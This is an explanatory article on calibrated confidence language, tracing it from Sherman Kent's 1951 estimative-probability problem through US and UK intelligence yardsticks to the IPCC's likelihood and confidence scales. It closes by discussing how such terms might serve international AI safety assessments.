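# Calibrated confidence language in expert declarations, from the IPCC to AI safety reports

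## What is calibrated confidence language, and where did it come from?

Calibrated confidence language is a fixed set of words for certainty, each with a published definition, that a group of experts agrees to use when reporting its findings. In such a system, "likely" means a particular range of probabilities that readers can look up. Intelligence agencies and scientific bodies use these systems mostly in assessments, where experts judge for decision-makers what the existing research or evidence shows. The best-known system belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The problem it addresses had already appeared in American intelligence work at the start of the Cold War.

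In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate, NIE 29-51, on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA panel that oversaw the text, the Board of National Estimates, described what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, the same question. Their answers ranged from 20-to-80 odds to 80-to-20.

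The Board's answers shook Kent most. A reader puzzled by the phrase could at least ask what it meant, but the people who produced the estimate hadn't noticed a problem. About twenty specialists had worked on the text, the Board had passed it, and a committee of agency heads had given it a final review. None of them had noticed that the people signing it disagreed by a factor of four about its main judgement, because the phrase was vague enough for all of them to accept without resolving their disagreement. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier ones had contained similar hidden disagreements.

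### Kent's table

With Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, Kent began matching words to odds. He explained the task using the example of an officer reporting the results of a photo reconnaissance mission. The officer can state as fact that there is an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, because the camera recorded it. He says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, because the evidence is circumstantial but strong enough to support odds of perhaps 90 percent. He says that the other country may "possibly" lengthen the runway, which nobody can know if that country has not yet decided. Kent wanted every judgement like the "almost certainly" one to use a word with known odds. He reserved "possible", without an adjective, for important matters on which the evidence supports no odds. "Serious possibility" broke this rule, because the adjective suggested odds without giving any.

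Kent and Foster first assigned numbers to eleven phrases, then saw that these distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers, with five bands: "almost certain" (93%, ±6 points), "probable" (75%, ±12), "chances about even" (50%, ±10), "probably not" (30%, ±10), and "almost certainly not" (7%, ±5).

The agencies never adopted the chart. Kent disparagingly called his opponents "poets", but he reported their case fairly. One argued that artificial definitions give ordinary words a false precision. Kent was more troubled by the objection that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will keep interpreting "probable" by feel however a glossary defines it. He deplored this but admitted it was true. Psychologists later tested the point in experiments. Even Kent's allies defined terms differently. Photo-interpreters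 had carefully defined "probable" to mean roughly what Kent meant by "almost certain". David Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

### What "likely" means in three official tables

Official rules came decades later. A National Intelligence University research paper traces the US rules to the attacks of September 2001 and to the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which contained unexplained confidence language. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluators to check whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly, and a directive on analytic standards followed in 2007. The present version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires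 analysts to choose from a table of seven probability bands. In Britain, according to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence developed a common "yardstick" in the early 2000s, and analysts across the intelligence assessment community now use an updated form. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current ranges. For the IPCC, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) refined the guidance for the two previous reports and used the phrase "calibrated language" for the result.

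All three tables contain the word "likely". Kent's chart has it too, as a synonym for "probable".

| Table | "Likely" | Next stronger term | How the ranges fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | 63–87% | "almost certain", 87–99% | separate bands, with some gaps |
| IPCC | 66–100% | "very likely", 90–100% | the stronger term lies inside the weaker |
| US directive | 55–80% | "very likely", 80–95% | bands meet at their edges |
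| UK yardstick | about 55–75% | "highly likely", about 80–90% | separate bands, with gaps |

An American or British intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author using the main scale would call it "about as likely as not". The analyst would call an event with a 97% chance "almost certain", while the IPCC author could correctly call it "likely", although a stronger term is available. So a reader who has learned from intelligence reports that "likely" leaves at least a one-in-five chance of being wrong will misread a climate report, where the same word may cover a near certainty. Kent's 65% for Yugoslavia would count as "likely" under the American and British tables but falls just short under the IPCC's, though Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the IPCC's boundaries as "fuzzy".

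Each of these ranges is a convention, not the true meaning of the word, and its purpose is to make people use the word in the same way. If the Board of 1951 had been obliged to pick a band, the member thinking of 20% and the member thinking of 80% would have discovered their disagreement before publication. The UK government gives a similar reason for its yardstick, which stops analysts from writing that something "might" happen and leaving the judgement unclear. It prefers words to bare percentages because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. By contrast, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to give the probability range instead of the verbal term when they have enough information.

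Official systems also separate probability from the quality of the grounds for it, which they usually call confidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the grounds for that figure are very strong. An analyst who knows little about a country may also put the chance of a coup there at 50%, but one good report could move that figure to 10% or 90%. The IPCC rates confidence on a five-step scale, and the UK uses three ratings. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

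### Two senses of "calibrated"

A vocabulary is calibrated when its terms have definitions. A source is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The similar wording can mislead, because an organisation can have either property without the other. A committee may define its terms perfectly and still be wrong most of the time, while a bookmaker may be very well calibrated without defining any terms.

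Suppose a panel publishes 100 statements, each with a probability of 70%, and someone checks them ten years later. The panel was well calibrated at that level if about 70 have come true, overconfident if only 50 have, and underconfident if 90 have. In the last case, readers acted on weaker statements than the panel could have given them.

How close to 70 is close enough? If the statements are independent of one another, the number that come true will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

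$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 4.6,$$

so even a perfectly calibrated panel would land anywhere between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time. A score of 64 is therefore no evidence against it. With ten statements the test is much weaker: a perfectly calibrated panel would get five or fewer right about 15% of the time. And statements in one report are seldom independent. If many of them rest on the same trend, they will tend to hold or fail together, and a hundred statements may carry little more information than a handful.

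Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Nobody can check a track record until the words have clear meanings, as ODNI notes in its directive, and this is the practical link between the two senses. Yugoslavia was not attacked in 1951. That does not refute Kent's 65% estimate, which left a 35% chance of no attack. But his estimate could be pooled with other 65% judgements and scored. "Serious possibility" could not, because it was compatible with any outcome and with almost any frequency of outcomes. Wide definitions also weaken the check. If 95 of 100 American judgements marked "likely" came true, the analysts would be underconfident by their own table, but the same score would fall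 within the IPCC's range for the word.

### Three bodies, and a possible declaration about AI

At the IPCC, scientists assess the published research on climate change. Representatives of 195 member states then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and a full round of reports takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*).

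The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on risks from advanced AI, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. According to the press release *International report maps AI safety landscape* (PR Newswire, 2026), it drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

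The UN General Assembly created the newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel must produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain, but it sets no rules. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that its findings need no UN approval.

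The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes "rapid, and in some areas accelerating, progress" in AI capabilities. It cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. That range is wide, since the task length would multiply by about 3.3 in a year at the slowest rate and by 8 at the fastest.

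They also show why the word "accelerating" needs a definition. AI acceleration means a sustained rise in the rate of AI progress, especially one caused by AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. If task length doubles at a steady pace, a chart with a linear scale curves upwards and looks like acceleration, but the growth rate is constant. It counts as rising only if the doubling time shortens and stays short. Two experts could both accept "accelerating" while meaning these different things, much as the Board's members did with "serious possibility".

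A declaration is a public statement by a recognised body that a defined condition holds, intended for others to act on. The Panel's sentence about progress is a looser observation, with no threshold for "accelerating", no probability and no consequence. A declaration of AI acceleration would need to define the condition, including what is measured and how long the rise must last.

The body would also have to choose between two main ways of stating its conclusions. It could give a probability, such as that AI progress has "very likely" accelerated by the agreed measure, with the range printed beside the term. Or it could issue a categorical finding, a yes-or-no or class-by-class determination such as "the threshold has been crossed". According to the United Nations report, leading AI developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds, but they define those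 thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. A categorical finding is easier to act on because a rule can be tied to it, but it leaves out how sure the experts were, even though someone had to decide how much certainty was enough. Timing makes the choice harder. The Panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they decide, but may find that it arrives too late to act on. Waiting until a categorical finding is possible may therefore take too long, while governments may do nothing with a probability issued earlier.

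Institutions must also settle who approves the words. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries. Pouget and colleagues record that the UK's procedures for the first International AI Safety Report gave the chair full editorial control. The UN Panel answers to its own members, who put their names to a "broad consensus" and need not each endorse every point. Kent knew that changes at this stage could bypass the approved terms. He wrote that his drafters could keep strictly to those terms, but asked who would tell the head of the CIA, who presided over the final review, that the revision he had just scribbled on yellow paper was not permissible.

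## How do the IPCC's likelihood and confidence terms work?

The IPCC's authors work in three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its effects and how people adapt to them, and Working Group III ways of limiting it. A physicist in the first group may have hundreds of climate model runs from which to calculate a probability, while a social scientist in the second may have a dozen case studies of how farmers cope with drought. Mastrandrea and colleagues had to write one set of rules for both. Their 2010 guidance note gives authors a five-step confidence scale for how well a finding is supported and a likelihood scale for how probable an outcome is. Authors rate most findings on only one of the two scales.

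### From evidence to a confidence level

Some of the first instructions are about group discussion. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they stay too close to figures from earlier reports. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each member of a chapter team write down a personal estimate of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. Kent also asked the members of his Board for their individual estimates in 1951, but only after their intelligence report had gone out.

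The team then judges the evidence for a possible finding by its type (theory, observations, model results, expert judgement), amount and quality, and by how consistently it supports one explanation. The team rates the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence lead to the same result.

IPCC author teams separately rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". This means agreement among the scientists who study the question, not just among those on the team. It differs from consistency, because ten studies that share a flawed method may have consistent results and specialists may still reject their conclusion. A few studies may be enough for high agreement if the result follows from well-understood physics.

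The two ratings form a matrix of nine combinations, and what authors may report depends on the combination:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | confidence or probability if possible | confidence or probability if possible | confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | no specific rule | no specific rule | confidence or probability if possible |
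| Low agreement | the two ratings only | no specific rule | confidence or probability if possible |

Where the table has "if possible", authors who can't reach a judgement report the evidence and agreement ratings instead, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". For the three combinations without a specific rule, they should still try to assign a confidence level.

IPCC teams combine their ratings of evidence and agreement, without a formula, into one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and agreement should mean higher confidence, but Mastrandrea and colleagues allow teams to give different levels to findings with the same pair of ratings. They also tell readers not to interpret the levels as probabilities.

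IPCC authors are supposed to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they included them. Because this leaves out most weakly supported findings, a summary can give nearly every finding high or medium confidence even when the field has many open questions.

### Adding a probability

Authors use a likelihood term only if they can support a probability, whether from statistics, from model results or from a formal survey of experts. The scale has seven main terms and three extra ones for occasional use:

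| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (extra term) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (extra term) | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (extra term) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so any outcome that is "very likely" is also "likely". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, with no upper limit, which suits authors who can defend a minimum probability but not a maximum. But Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the language that conveys the most information, so a team that is confident the probability is 97% should use a stronger term than "likely".

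A likelihood term may look like the output of a calculation, but it often involves a good deal of judgement, and teams sometimes have good reason to choose a weaker term than their calculations suggest. For the 2013 report, Working Group I calculated how much the world would warm under various emissions scenarios, and took the range that contained the middle 90% of the model results. By the table, the group could have called this range "very likely". It chose "likely" because the models might share errors that the spread of their results doesn't reveal. The group also relied on judgement in the 2007 report, because it had estimates from several kinds of model and no formula for combining them. It settled on a likely range from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it, so an average of 3°C gave a range of 1.8°C to 4.8°C. The range extended further above the average than below it because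 warming may reduce the ability of land and sea to absorb carbon dioxide, which would add to the warming.

An invented example shows how the two scales fit together. Suppose a chapter team is assessing how rainfall in a region will change by the end of the century. If its members can't tell whether rainfall will rise or fall, they assign no confidence level. They report the evidence and agreement, and explain what would push rainfall in either direction. They shouldn't call an increase "about as likely as not", because that term stands for a probability, and Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using it to express a lack of knowledge. If the team knows the direction of the change but has little idea of its size, a confidence level is appropriate. If it can give a range, such as a fall of between 5% and 20%, it should attach a likelihood to that range if it can. If it has a full probability distribution,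 it should publish the distribution, including the unlikely but possibly disastrous values at the ends.

When IPCC authors give a probability, their confidence in the finding should normally be high or very high, and they don't have to state it. "Very likely" on its own therefore implies high or very high confidence. If their confidence is lower, they have to say so.

Some findings depend on others, and here authors should rate the cause and the effect separately. Imagine a 10% chance that an ice sheet passes some threshold, and a 95% chance that sea level then rises by at least a metre. The chance of getting a metre of sea-level rise in this way is

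$$0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.095,$$

or just under 10%. The rise is "extremely likely" once the ice sheet has passed the threshold, but a reader who misses the condition will overestimate the risk about tenfold.

### Traceable accounts and statements of fact

"Medium confidence" reveals little about why the authors weren't more confident. They must therefore support each confidence or likelihood rating for a key finding with a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the finding. It may also set out the standards of evidence they applied, the assumptions they made and how they reconciled conflicting results. Each key finding in a chapter's summary refers to the section with its account, so a sceptical reader can look up the grounds for a rating and dispute them.

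Outside reviewers can dispute the ratings before publication. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing written for two IPCC workshops but not endorsed by the IPCC, describes the procedure. From the first formal draft onwards, the report's authors must answer every reviewer comment, either accepting it or explaining why they don't. The IPCC publishes the comments and answers once governments have accepted the report.

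If the evidence and understanding are overwhelming, authors may also state a finding as fact, without an uncertainty term. The best-known early example is from 2007, when Working Group I called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal", citing rising air and ocean temperatures, melting snow and ice, and a rising sea level.

Mastrandrea and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "overwhelming", so a statement of fact falls outside the likelihood scale rather than one step above "virtually certain". Readers may not know whether a sentence has no likelihood or confidence term because it is beyond doubt or because it is background that nobody rated.

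### A worked example: climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. Nobody can measure it directly. In the Sixth Assessment Report, Working Group I (2021) gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

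By definition, the likely range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. This leaves up to 34% outside it, or about one chance in three. The very likely range leaves up to 10% outside. The definitions don't settle how much of this lies at each end, but such ranges conventionally leave equal probabilities above and below. If both terms also take their minimum values, the probabilities are:

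| Climate sensitivity | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 5% |
| 2–2.5°C | 12% |
| 2.5–4°C (the likely range) | 66% |
| 4–5°C | 12% |
| Above 5°C | 5% |

On this reading, there is a 17% chance that the sensitivity is above 4°C. A planner who treats the likely range as the limits of what could happen would ignore that chance. The very likely range extends 1°C below the best estimate and 2°C above it, so surprises on the high side could be larger.

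The IPCC also had high confidence in the lower bound of the very likely range for climate sensitivity, 2°C, but only medium confidence in the upper bound, 5°C. Studies of past climates, temperature records and physical processes such as cloud formation all helped to rule out very low values, and the IPCC judged it virtually certain that the sensitivity is above 1.5°C. It couldn't rule out values above 5°C in the same way.

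So the two 5% tails in the table are not equally well supported. New research is more likely to change the figure for sensitivities above 5°C than the one for sensitivities below 2°C. "Medium confidence" means that the probability itself rests on weaker support, so a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall might reasonably leave a larger margin. The term does not mean a 50% chance that the upper bound is right, and it cannot validly be multiplied by the 90%.

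Earlier reports gave different ranges. In 2007 Working Group I put the likely range at 2°C to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. The likely range was 2.5°C wide in 2007, 3°C wide in 2013 and 1.5°C wide in 2021. More research at first left the authors less certain, and they could report this in the same terms they later used to report progress.

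### How the system changed

In the first two rounds of reports, in 1990 and 1995, each chapter team expressed certainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report. Their confidence scale had the five levels that the IPCC still uses, but each level then stood for a range of probabilities. They also suggested phrases to describe the state of knowledge, such as "competing explanations" and "speculative".

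Working Group II adopted the confidence scale for its 2001 volume. Working Group I preferred a likelihood scale, and its terms didn't yet overlap: "likely" meant 66–90% and "very likely" 90–99%, in separate bands like Kent's. The overlap arrived with the next guidance, from the IPCC (2005), in which "likely" became anything above 66% and "very likely" anything above 90%. The same document changed the numbers behind the confidence levels:

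| Confidence | Moss and Schneider, 2000 | IPCC guidance, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95–100% | at least 9 chances in 10 |
| High | 67–95% | about 8 in 10 |
| Medium | 33–67% | about 5 in 10 |
| Low | 5–33% | about 2 in 10 |
| Very low | 0–5% | less than 1 in 10 |

The threshold for "very high confidence" fell from 95% in 2001 to 90% in 2007, so a reader comparing the two reports could easily mistake a change of definition for a change in the science.

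Having two numerical scales was a bigger problem. The 2005 guidance used confidence for whether a model, analysis or statement was correct, and likelihood for whether a well-defined outcome had happened or would happen. A forecast is a statement about an outcome, so either scale could apply. An author could express "high confidence" that a glacier would disappear by 2050, meaning about an 80% chance of being right, or call its disappearance "likely", meaning a chance of more than 66%. The guidance gave no clear reason to prefer one to the other.

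In the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, the working groups used different scales. Working Group I mostly used likelihood, and Working Group II used both likelihood and confidence. Working Group III used only the ratings for evidence and agreement, which suited the social science it dealt with. In a report to governments, the IPCC (2010) acknowledged that the distinction between the measures had not been completely clear and that inconsistent use had confused readers.

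The leaders of the three working groups met at Jasper Ridge in California in July 2010 and decided to revise the guidance. On 30 August the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published an independent review of the IPCC that criticised some of the confidence levels in the 2007 report. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* lists the review's six recommendations about uncertainty, with the working group leaders' responses.

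The new guidance followed most of the Council's advice. The Council wanted authors to show how they had reached their ratings, so the guidance explicitly required a traceable account for every key finding, which the 2005 guidance had only mentioned. The Council also wanted authors to stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The new guidance removed the numbers from that scale, so "high confidence" no longer meant about 8 chances in 10. As the Council had asked, it reserved probabilities for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence behind them.

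Other recommendations had a weaker effect. The Council recommended that every working group use the ratings for evidence and agreement in its summaries. Under the new guidance, every team has to make these ratings but may print only the confidence level or likelihood derived from them. A government official who reads "medium confidence" in a summary then has to check the chapter to learn whether the evidence was thin or the experts disagreed. The Council also asked for numbers beside the words. The IPCC leaders promised to display the definitions more often and encouraged authors to give exact figures where they could, but did not require a number next to each term. The Council wanted formal surveys of experts wherever practical, but the IPCC leaders encouraged authors to use them "when appropriate".

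Mastrandrea and colleagues finished the guidance in November 2010, and governments accepted it in May 2011. All three working groups have used its approach since the Fifth Assessment Report, although they still emphasize different parts of it. Working Group I uses likelihood terms the most because it has the most quantitative evidence.

The 2010 guidance also appears to apply in the current cycle, which will produce the Seventh Assessment Report. In February 2026, Skea and colleagues, who include the IPCC's chair, still cited it as the basis for the IPCC's confidence statements. According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), 650 people had already attended the first joint meeting of authors in December 2025, and Working Group I had rough drafts of its ten chapters by early February. The account of this work mentions no new guidance on uncertainty.

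The way IPCC authors assess uncertainty may still change. One aim of the February workshops was to consider whether systematic reviews, which search for and select studies by fixed rules, could improve it. Skea and colleagues point to GRADE, a method from medical research, as a complement to the existing guidance. Reviewers using GRADE check a body of evidence for five specific weaknesses, such as biased studies and imprecise results. Skea and colleagues refer to a preprint by Miersch and colleagues (2026), *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, for ways of combining such methods. The number of papers on climate change doubles every five to six years, which makes it harder for a team to judge all the evidence by hand. AI tools could help to find and sort the papers, but Skea and colleagues want human experts to keep assigning the ratings, partly because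 general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The main finding on whether humans are warming the planet has appeared in every assessment since 1995, with growing certainty:

| Year | Claim | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | There is a discernible human influence on global climate | "the balance of evidence suggests", with no defined term |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | "likely", then 66–90% |
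| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | "very likely", above 90% |
| 2013 | Humans caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 | "extremely likely", 95–100% |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "unequivocal", a statement of fact |

The 1995 wording shows the problems that the later scales were meant to fix. "The balance of evidence" could mean 51% or 90%. "Discernible", an adjective that authors and government delegates had to negotiate, meant that scientists could detect an influence, but it didn't indicate how large that influence was. A reader could therefore accept the sentence and still believe that most of the warming was natural.

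In 2001 Working Group I made a claim about size, "most of the warming", and attached a likelihood term with a defined probability to it. The term appeared in the body of the summary, under a headline that mentioned only "new and stronger evidence". The stated probability that the claim was wrong fell from between 10% and 34% in 2001 to less than 10% in 2007 and at most 5% in 2013.

The probability rose across the table, but the claim also changed. The 2001 and 2007 findings were about greenhouse gases alone. The 2013 finding was about everything humans do to the climate, including pollution by aerosols, tiny airborne particles that mostly cool it. The 2021 finding is weaker in one respect than those three, because it doesn't state that humans caused most of the warming. It is closer to the 1995 claim that there is a human influence, but it expresses no doubt.

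Authors can nearly always gain certainty by claiming less. In 2005 the IPCC told them not to trivialise statements just to increase confidence in them. Mastrandrea and colleagues asked in 2010 for findings general enough to reflect the evidence but not so general that they lose their substance. To judge whether the science has advanced between two reports, a reader has to compare the claims before comparing the certainty terms.

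The 2021 report separately estimated that humans had warmed the Earth's surface by 1.07°C between the late 19th century and the decade 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. Measured warming over the same period was about 1.06°C, so the best estimate attributes essentially all of it to humans. Even the bottom of the likely range is about three-quarters of the total. The headline no longer included the claim that humans caused most of the warming, but the claim still followed from these figures.

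## Are the IPCC's two scales coherent, and have its statements proved right?

In 2013 Working Group I judged that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, and gave the judgement "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but the IPCC's guidance has no rule for whether readers should lower that minimum a little when confidence is medium.

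There are good reasons to want both measures. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use the example of a criminal trial, where jurors should have concrete evidence before they convict, even if guilt seems very likely. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed over the fence without paying. Someone picked at random from the crowd is 99% likely to have done so, but no court should convict them on that basis.

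IPCC authors don't agree on how the likelihood and confidence scales fit together. Some use them interchangeably, choosing a likelihood term when the evidence is numerical and a confidence level when it isn't. To them, "very likely" and "very high confidence" express about the same trust in a finding. Others treat a likelihood term as the output of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence as their own judgement of whether to believe it. On this second view, "likely (medium confidence)" gives the model's probability but not the authors' own, which the reader has to guess.

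Philosophers also struggle to decide what kind of probability the IPCC reports. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's likelihoods cannot all be read as frequencies (how often a result would occur over many repetitions), nor all as credences (how strongly a person believes a claim), which are the usual readings.

### Two confidence levels for one quantity

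The 2013 report gave three findings about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

| Climate sensitivity | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5°C and 4.5°C | likely | high |
| Below 1°C | extremely unlikely | high |
| Above 6°C | very unlikely | medium |

A natural reading, that scientists knew more about low and middling values than about very high ones, conflicts with the fact that the probabilities have to add up to 100%. If there is at least a 66% chance that the sensitivity lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, there is at most a 34% chance that it lies above 6°C. The second claim follows from the first by subtraction, so it ought to have the same high confidence. Yet the IPCC gave only medium confidence to its statement about values above 6°C. That statement, "very unlikely above 6°C", is also the same claim as "very likely 6°C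 or below", so the IPCC had given medium confidence to a claim about the values scientists were supposed to know well.

In 2018, the philosophers Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed solving this problem by attaching the confidence level to the probability statement instead of to the range of temperatures. "At most a 34% chance of exceeding 6°C" can then have high confidence while "at most a 10% chance" has medium confidence, because the second claim is more precise and needs more support.

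Their model starts from a set of probability functions. Each function is one complete opinion about climate sensitivity and gives a probability for every range of values. The author team sorts the functions into tiers, with the most plausible in the top tier. For a medium-confidence finding, the team might use only the top tier. For high confidence it would add the second tier, and so on down. At each level it reports the lowest and highest probabilities that any function in the set gives. If $L$ is the set for some confidence level, the range for an outcome $x$ is

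$$\left[\min_{p \in L} p(x),\ \max_{p \in L} p(x)\right].$$

Their own illustration has two functions in the top tier and three in the next. The probabilities below are invented:

| Function | Tier | Chance of 1.5–4.5°C | Chance of more than 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | top | 85% | 1% |
| B | top | 72% | 9% |
| C | second | 78% | 4% |
| D | second | 70% | 12% |
| E | second | 66% | 18% |

Using only functions A and B, the team finds that the chance of exceeding 6°C is between 1% and 9%, so it can write "very unlikely (medium confidence)". High confidence requires all five functions, which widens the range to 1–18%, so the team has to write "unlikely" instead. The chance of a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C is 72–85% at medium confidence and 66–85% at high confidence, and "likely" covers both. The five functions therefore reproduce the pattern of the 2013 findings without contradiction. By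 this standard, findings about one quantity are consistent if some nested family of functions could produce them all.

Every higher-confidence range contains the lower-confidence ones, so more confidence can never make a range narrower. Authors can also raise their confidence without new research by widening the range, as most people do when asked what time they will be home.

Under the model, confidence also has its own use, because it can record growth in the research behind a range even when the range doesn't change. The reports of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013 all gave 1.5°C to 4.5°C as the range for climate sensitivity, although the research behind it grew a great deal over that period.

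### Higher stakes, higher confidence

In a 2017 article, the three philosophers connected their model to a decision rule that Hill had developed. Under this rule, the more a decision-maker stands to lose, the more confidence they should demand, and so the more functions they should take into account. When the probabilities are ranges, the decision-maker still needs a way to choose between options. A cautious method is to calculate the worst expected result of each option and pick the option whose worst result is least bad.

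Suppose a town faces a flood that will happen only if climate sensitivity is above 6°C. It can spend £12,000 to protect a storage depot from £100,000 in losses, and £12 million to protect a hospital from £100 million in losses. A planner who used a single probability of 9% would protect neither, since the expected losses are £9,000 and £9 million. Under Hill's rule, the planner might settle for medium confidence about the depot. The highest probability in the medium-confidence set is 9%, so the planner still wouldn't protect it. For the hospital, the planner would demand high confidence. The highest probability is then 18% and the expected loss £18 million, so the town should protect the hospital.

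When the stakes are modest, a reader can therefore use the stated range for "likely (medium confidence)". A high-stakes decision needs the wider range that the authors could defend with high confidence, which a finding with a single pair of terms doesn't include. How much confidence a decision about a hospital needs is a value judgement that the rule leaves open.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the model, focuses on where the functions would come from. Each function might be a candidate for the true physical chance. Confidence would then be how strongly the authors believe that the set contains the true one. This is coherent, but it doesn't suit climate sensitivity, because the spread of published estimates comes mostly from incomplete knowledge rather than physical randomness.

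The functions might instead be opinions that a reasonable expert could hold. Each would then have to take account of all the evidence, and IPCC authors seldom have even one such function. Sherwood and colleagues made one of the first serious attempts in 2020, for climate sensitivity. Their analysis relied on one particular starting assumption and treated the lines of evidence as independent. Climate sensitivity is unusually well studied, and there is less to work with for quantities such as monsoon rainfall. Even if authors had a full set of functions, they would have no accepted criterion for ranking them.

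Authors could also sort the probability curves in published studies, as Bradley and his colleagues appear to have intended. But most studies use only part of the evidence, so their results should be combined rather than ranked. Suppose two independent studies start from even odds and each finds a 10% chance that climate sensitivity is below 2°C. Each has moved the odds from 1:1 to 1:9. Together they move the odds to 1:81, a chance of about 1.2%, but a team that sorted the two results into tiers would report 10% at every confidence level.

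These objections are serious if the model is meant as a procedure for writing reports. Bradley and his colleagues accept that the IPCC would first need a common scale, so that "high confidence" meant the same thing to every team. The decision rule has the same weakness, because a planner can't consult a wider set of functions if nobody has produced one. The objections matter less for the narrower logical point that two confidence levels for one quantity need not contradict each other.

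### How authors use the terms

Katharine Mach, who helped write the 2010 guidance, led a review of the uncertainty terms in the Fifth Assessment Report. She and her colleagues reported in 2017 that author teams combined confidence and likelihood in different ways, and often didn't show how. Some teams that doubted their models chose a weaker likelihood term. Mach's group proposed replacing the confidence scale with a description of the state of scientific understanding as "limited", "emerging", "medium", "divergent" or "robust", while keeping the likelihood scale unchanged. The IPCC kept the existing framework for the Sixth Assessment Report, to stay consistent with the Fifth.

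In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted the confidence and likelihood terms, which the IPCC prints in italics, in Working Group I's 2013 volume. They found 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the two summaries and every chapter except the introduction. They then ranked the terms by strength, from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high") for confidence and from 1 ("about as likely as not") to 6 ("virtually certain") for likelihood. They gave "very unlikely" the same rank as "very likely" because both express the same certainty about an outcome.

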